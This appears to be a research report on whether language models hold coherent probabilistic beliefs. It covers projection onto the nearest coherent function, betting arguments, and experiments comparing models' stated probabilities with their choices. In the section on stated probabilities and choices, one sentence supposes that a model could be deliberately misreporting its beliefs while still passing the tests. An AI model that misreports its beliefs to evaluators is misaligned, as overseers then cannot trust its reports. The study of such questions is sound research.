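In Goldstein's example, A and B can't both be true, and a model spreads its token probabilities over three coherent hypotheses about how likely A and B are. When asked for the probability of A, it gives a token probability of 0.4 to "30%", 0.3 to "10%" and 0.3 to "20%". If it always writes the most likely answer, it says 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", two of the hypotheses agree on 30%, so that answer has a combined token probability of 0.6 and the model writes it.

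| | Token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Likeliest answer to each question | | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average of the hypotheses | | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Nearest coherent to the likeliest answers | | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

If the model also uses these answers as prices, a bettor can sell it separate $1 bets on A and on B for a total of 70 cents and buy a $1 bet on "A or B" from it for 30 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses 40 cents.

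Goldstein points out that a person with this uncertainty would report the weighted average, which is coherent. The last row of the table, which this report adds, shows that projection doesn't recover that average. So even when a model's answers come from a coherent function, that function need not be the nearest coherent one. If the model instead samples its answers from the token probabilities, any single set of answers may be even less coherent. But the average over many repetitions approaches 0.21, 0.25 and 0.46, so in this example averaging would recover the coherent function.

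The argument applies only to models whose token probabilities are spread out, with less than 0.5 on the most likely hypothesis. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answers when asked the stock questions again, so its token probabilities were usually much more concentrated than that. It was still incoherent, and Goldstein's mechanism doesn't explain why.

Goldstein also argues that interpretationists can't dismiss these failures as noise. If an organism maximised expected utility 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random, the best explanation of its behaviour would be that it mostly maximises expected utility. But a language model's outputs, according to Goldstein, are better explained by its token probabilities.

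Token probabilities predict a model's next word extremely well, but that doesn't seem enough to show that the model has no beliefs. A list of these probabilities doesn't explain why the model's estimate of the probability of kidney disease goes with its decision to test the patient. A complete account of someone's neurons would also predict their behaviour, and most people wouldn't conclude that the person has no beliefs. It is better to ask whether attributing beliefs to the model lets an observer predict new answers from old ones.

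Some researchers look for the beliefs inside the model instead. Goldstein discusses a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues to define a model's credence as the probability of its affirmative answers divided by the combined probability of its affirmative and negative ones. Goldstein objects that such numbers don't function as beliefs, because a person's beliefs combine with their desires to produce an action, whereas a model's token probabilities select the words directly. The difference may be less sharp than this suggests, since a model can reach a decision after many steps of written reasoning about downsides and probabilities. Still, it means that finding coherent numbers inside a network wouldn't be enough to show what the model believes.

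Goldstein allows that a model may be coherent within one conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. Perhaps each conversation then has its own agent that lasts only as long as the conversation. If so, projecting answers from fourteen separate conversations is like pooling the forecasts of fourteen people. The pooled forecast may be excellent, but it need not be what any of them believes.

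A model's opinion about a case seems to depend partly on its training and partly on what it has just written. In the experiment where Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, they also tested whether a model's answers after one piece of reasoning predicted its answers after another. They usually did, but answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin.

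### Random numbers also have a nearest coherent function

Every list of numbers has exactly one nearest coherent list by Euclidean distance, so the existence of that list is not evidence of belief. For example, suppose a random number generator gives 0.83 as the probability of rain and 0.91 as the probability of no rain. The nearest coherent credences are 0.46 and 0.54, but no one would conclude that the generator thinks rain is slightly less likely than not.

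A small distance from coherence doesn't show that the nearest coherent function is what the model believes, either. Random answers to two unrelated questions are always coherent, because the questions don't constrain each other. Dies and colleagues found near-coherent probabilities with their probes, but this is also weak evidence, since training the probes on correct labels could produce much of the same pattern.

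The nearest coherent function also depends on which questions the tester asks. If the model answers 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the nearest coherent credence in rain is 0.55. If the tester then rewords the rain question and the model answers 0.7, the nearest credence rises to 0.6. But the model's original credence in rain can't have depended on whether the tester would ask another question. The measurement view can accept this, because an extra reading can improve an estimate without changing the thing measured. However, it rules out defining the model's credence as the function nearest to whatever answers the tester collected.

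Projection can also attribute certainties that no one expressed. The coherent credences nearest to the original rain and train reports give zero probability to a late train on a dry day, a combination nobody had asked about. One could check whether the model shares that certainty by offering it a bet that costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the day is dry and the train is late. If the model takes the bet, it presumably gives the combination some probability.

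Interpretationists have answers to all these points. They can count a coherent function as the agent's beliefs only if it predicts the agent's behaviour well, which rules out the function fitted to the random numbers. If several functions fit equally well, they can choose the simplest. They can also use choices as evidence alongside reports, so that accepting the 5-cent bet counts against the interpretation on which the agent considers a late train on a dry day impossible.

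How well a function must predict is a matter of judgment. Goldstein suggests that it might be enough for a model to behave coherently as often as people do, since we attribute beliefs to people. This standard would be useful because researchers could give the same questions to models and people.

These replies make interpretationism much more plausible, but the belief is now the coherent function that best fits all of a model's reports and choices, including ones that no one has asked for. Projection uses a handful of reports, so it can only estimate that function, and the estimate may be poor.

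### What noise can and cannot explain

If a model's reports are coherent credences plus random error, averaging them over repetitions and wordings should make the incoherence shrink toward zero. In Potash's tests, some incoherence clearly persisted across wordings for four of the seven models, and the data for the other three were compatible with pure noise.

Persistent incoherence doesn't refute the measurement view, because an instrument can be wrong in the same way every time. Matta and colleagues observe that a broken probability rule counts only against the combination of two assumptions, that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the method measures them accurately. They suggest testing the method separately by rewording the questions and answers. If its numbers stay the same under rewording and still break the rules, the beliefs are probably incoherent. But none of the three methods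 they tried was stable under both kinds of rewording, so they couldn't use this test to tell whether the beliefs or the measurements were at fault.

Projection can fail to recover a model's credences even if the distortion is entirely in the reporting. Suppose a model has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three members of a partition, and reports each after moving it a fifth of the way towards one half, as in Zhu and Griffiths' sampling theory.

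| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True credence | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Report | 0.580 | 0.340 | 0.180 | 1.10 |
| Nearest coherent credence | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.147 | 1.00 |

Projection corrects the sum but moves the first credence further from its true value. Subtracting 0.1 from each report and dividing by 0.8 would undo the pull and recover all three credences exactly, but this requires knowing how the model distorts its credences.

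So the measurement view supports projection only when the errors are random and the tester has few answers. The rules of probability then add useful information. With many answers, averaging alone would bring the numbers close to coherence. When the errors are systematic, the nearest coherent function is generally not the one behind the reports.

Lindley and colleagues give an example in which random error alone makes the nearest coherent credence differ from the best estimate of what the forecaster believes. The forecaster's single report of 0.82 is coherent, so projection leaves it unchanged. But given what they assume about this forecaster's usual credences and the size of the reporting errors, the best estimate of the true credence is 0.80.

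### Two authors in the training text

Dragonevskiy's example of two disagreeing authors shows how a model could give inconsistent answers without any mistake in its predictions. The model gives the claim 0.8 in format 1 and 0.2 in format 2 because those are the probabilities that a text in each format comes from the asserting author. If the authors write equally many texts and each uses their preferred format for a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of them, these probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2 by Bayes' theorem, so they differ by ρ. If $1 bets on the claim are priced at the model's probabilities, a bettor who buys one at the lower price and sells one at the higher price keeps the difference, here 60 cents, whether or not the claim is true.

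The format is evidence about who wrote the text, so one might object that nothing here is irrational. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user chooses the format freely, so it is not evidence about the claim itself. Training on prediction does not teach the model this, so predicting the training texts perfectly is different from answering a user well.

That is a good reason to want the two answers to agree, but it doesn't make the nearest coherent answer the model's belief. If the model answers 0.8 and 0.2, the nearest coherent answer is 0.5, which neither author would accept. It equals the share of texts that assert the claim only because the example is symmetrical. If 70% of the texts were by the author who asserts the claim, the model would give about 0.90 in format 1 and 0.37 in format 2. The nearest coherent answer would then be 0.64, which is neither author's opinion nor the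 share of texts that assert the claim.

The model in this example has a coherent set of probabilities, but they concern what an author will write in a given format. Treating them as credences about the claim creates the inconsistency. This is probably the best argument for scepticism, because it identifies a definite state behind the answers that isn't a belief about the subject of the question. It is unclear how far the argument applies to today's assistants, because developers first train them to continue texts as their authors would, then train them further to give helpful and correct answers.

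### Stated probabilities and choices

If a reported probability expresses a belief, it should help to explain what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They used four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated each case five times.

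Their main test is whether the report contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its choice. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients has the condition, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If half of the 40 are ill but only a sixth of the 60 are, the model's choices depended on information that its reports left out.

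All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often not by much. Adding the model's choice to its reported probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5. It brought no improvement for several combinations. A coherent function fitted only to the reports would therefore miss some of what guided the choices, particularly Llama's.

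The researchers also checked whether higher reported probabilities went with choices that make more sense when the patient is ill. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever. Both tests are necessary because an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random would pass the test of missing information, since it has no information to leave out. Even a model that passed both might be deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it.

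A separate test of coherence compared a model's direct probability for a condition with the one implied by its answers about different groups of patients. Models that did well on the tests of their choices didn't necessarily do well on this one. That fits the realist view, on which incoherent credences can still guide action well.

Smolin and Wilder came closer to a direct test of whether a belief lies behind a model's answers. They gave each case a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. A reported probability varies randomly around *z*. The chance of a "yes" decision rises with *z* according to

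log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β above zero.

They estimated α and β for each question from one group of cases. In new cases, they worked out *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured success partly by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made no detectable difference.

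Some of the decisions were bets that gained *r* points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. Such a bet is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is one third if *r* is 2. Other prompts posed the same decision by stating the threshold directly or by penalizing a missed case *r* times as much as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail, switched decisions close to the right probability in every version. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities. Their reports contained information about which events they treated as more likely, but one couldn't treat them as prices at which the models would trade.

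This is good evidence that the reports of strong models reflect something that also guides their choices, which makes the sceptical view harder to maintain for those models. But in the earlier findings that Smolin and Wilder cite, including work by Pal and colleagues (2025), models' stated beliefs didn't match their actions.

But the experiment doesn't show that the state is coherent, because it fitted each belief separately. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in rain that guides all its answers about rain, and a credence of 0.5 in no rain that guides all its answers about dry weather. It would pass the test perfectly on both topics. A realist would expect this, and the nearest coherent credences would both differ from the ones the model actually has.

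### A decisive experiment

Deciding between the positions would require fitting a coherent function to some of a model's answers and testing whether it predicts the model's other answers and choices better than the raw reports do.

1. Ask for the probabilities of a set of related propositions, in separate conversations and several wordings, until the averages settle.
2. Keep the sets that are still incoherent. If the incoherence was only noise, it has gone by now, and the raw and corrected numbers make nearly the same predictions.
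3. Calculate the nearest coherent credences.
4. In new conversations, offer the model choices that depend on the same propositions, and vary the probability at which its best choice changes.
5. Score each set of numbers on how well it predicts the choices.

Suppose a model's averages remain at 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. It has to decide whether to hire a tent for an outdoor party, where rain without a tent would cost $100. If the tent costs $57, hiring it makes sense with a credence in rain of 0.6 but not with one of 0.55. The tester can vary the price to find where the model stops hiring the tent.

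The wording of the choice matters because a prompt that mentions "the chance that it rains" may lead the model to produce its usual 0.6 and compare it with the price. The tester should therefore describe the choice in three ways, one about the risk of rain, one about the hope of a dry day, and one that uses neither phrase. A switch near $55 in all three would favour the coherent function. A switch near $60 in the rain version and near $50 in the dry-day version would support the realist, because each incoherent credence would be guiding its own choices. If the switching point also moved with irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tent, the sceptic would have the better explanation.

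A similar test works for held-out reports. In the stock example, a coherent function fitted to the two narrow ranges would predict 0.7833 for the wide one, but the model gave 0.8167. A second predictor, fitted to the model's answers about other stocks without requiring coherence, might learn that the model usually gives wide ranges about 0.03 more than the sum of their parts. If this predictor did better on new answers, the incoherence would be a regular feature of the model's judgments that the coherent function leaves out. The answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected should be enough for this test, although they include no choices.

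The test needs two controls. Each predictor should use the same number of answers, because otherwise projection might predict better only because it combines two noisy answers while the other predictor uses one. The tester should also try to predict the model's choices from a different model's forecasts. If those work equally well, the coherent function may have captured the evidence in the prompt, which any competent forecaster would use, rather than anything particular to the model being tested.
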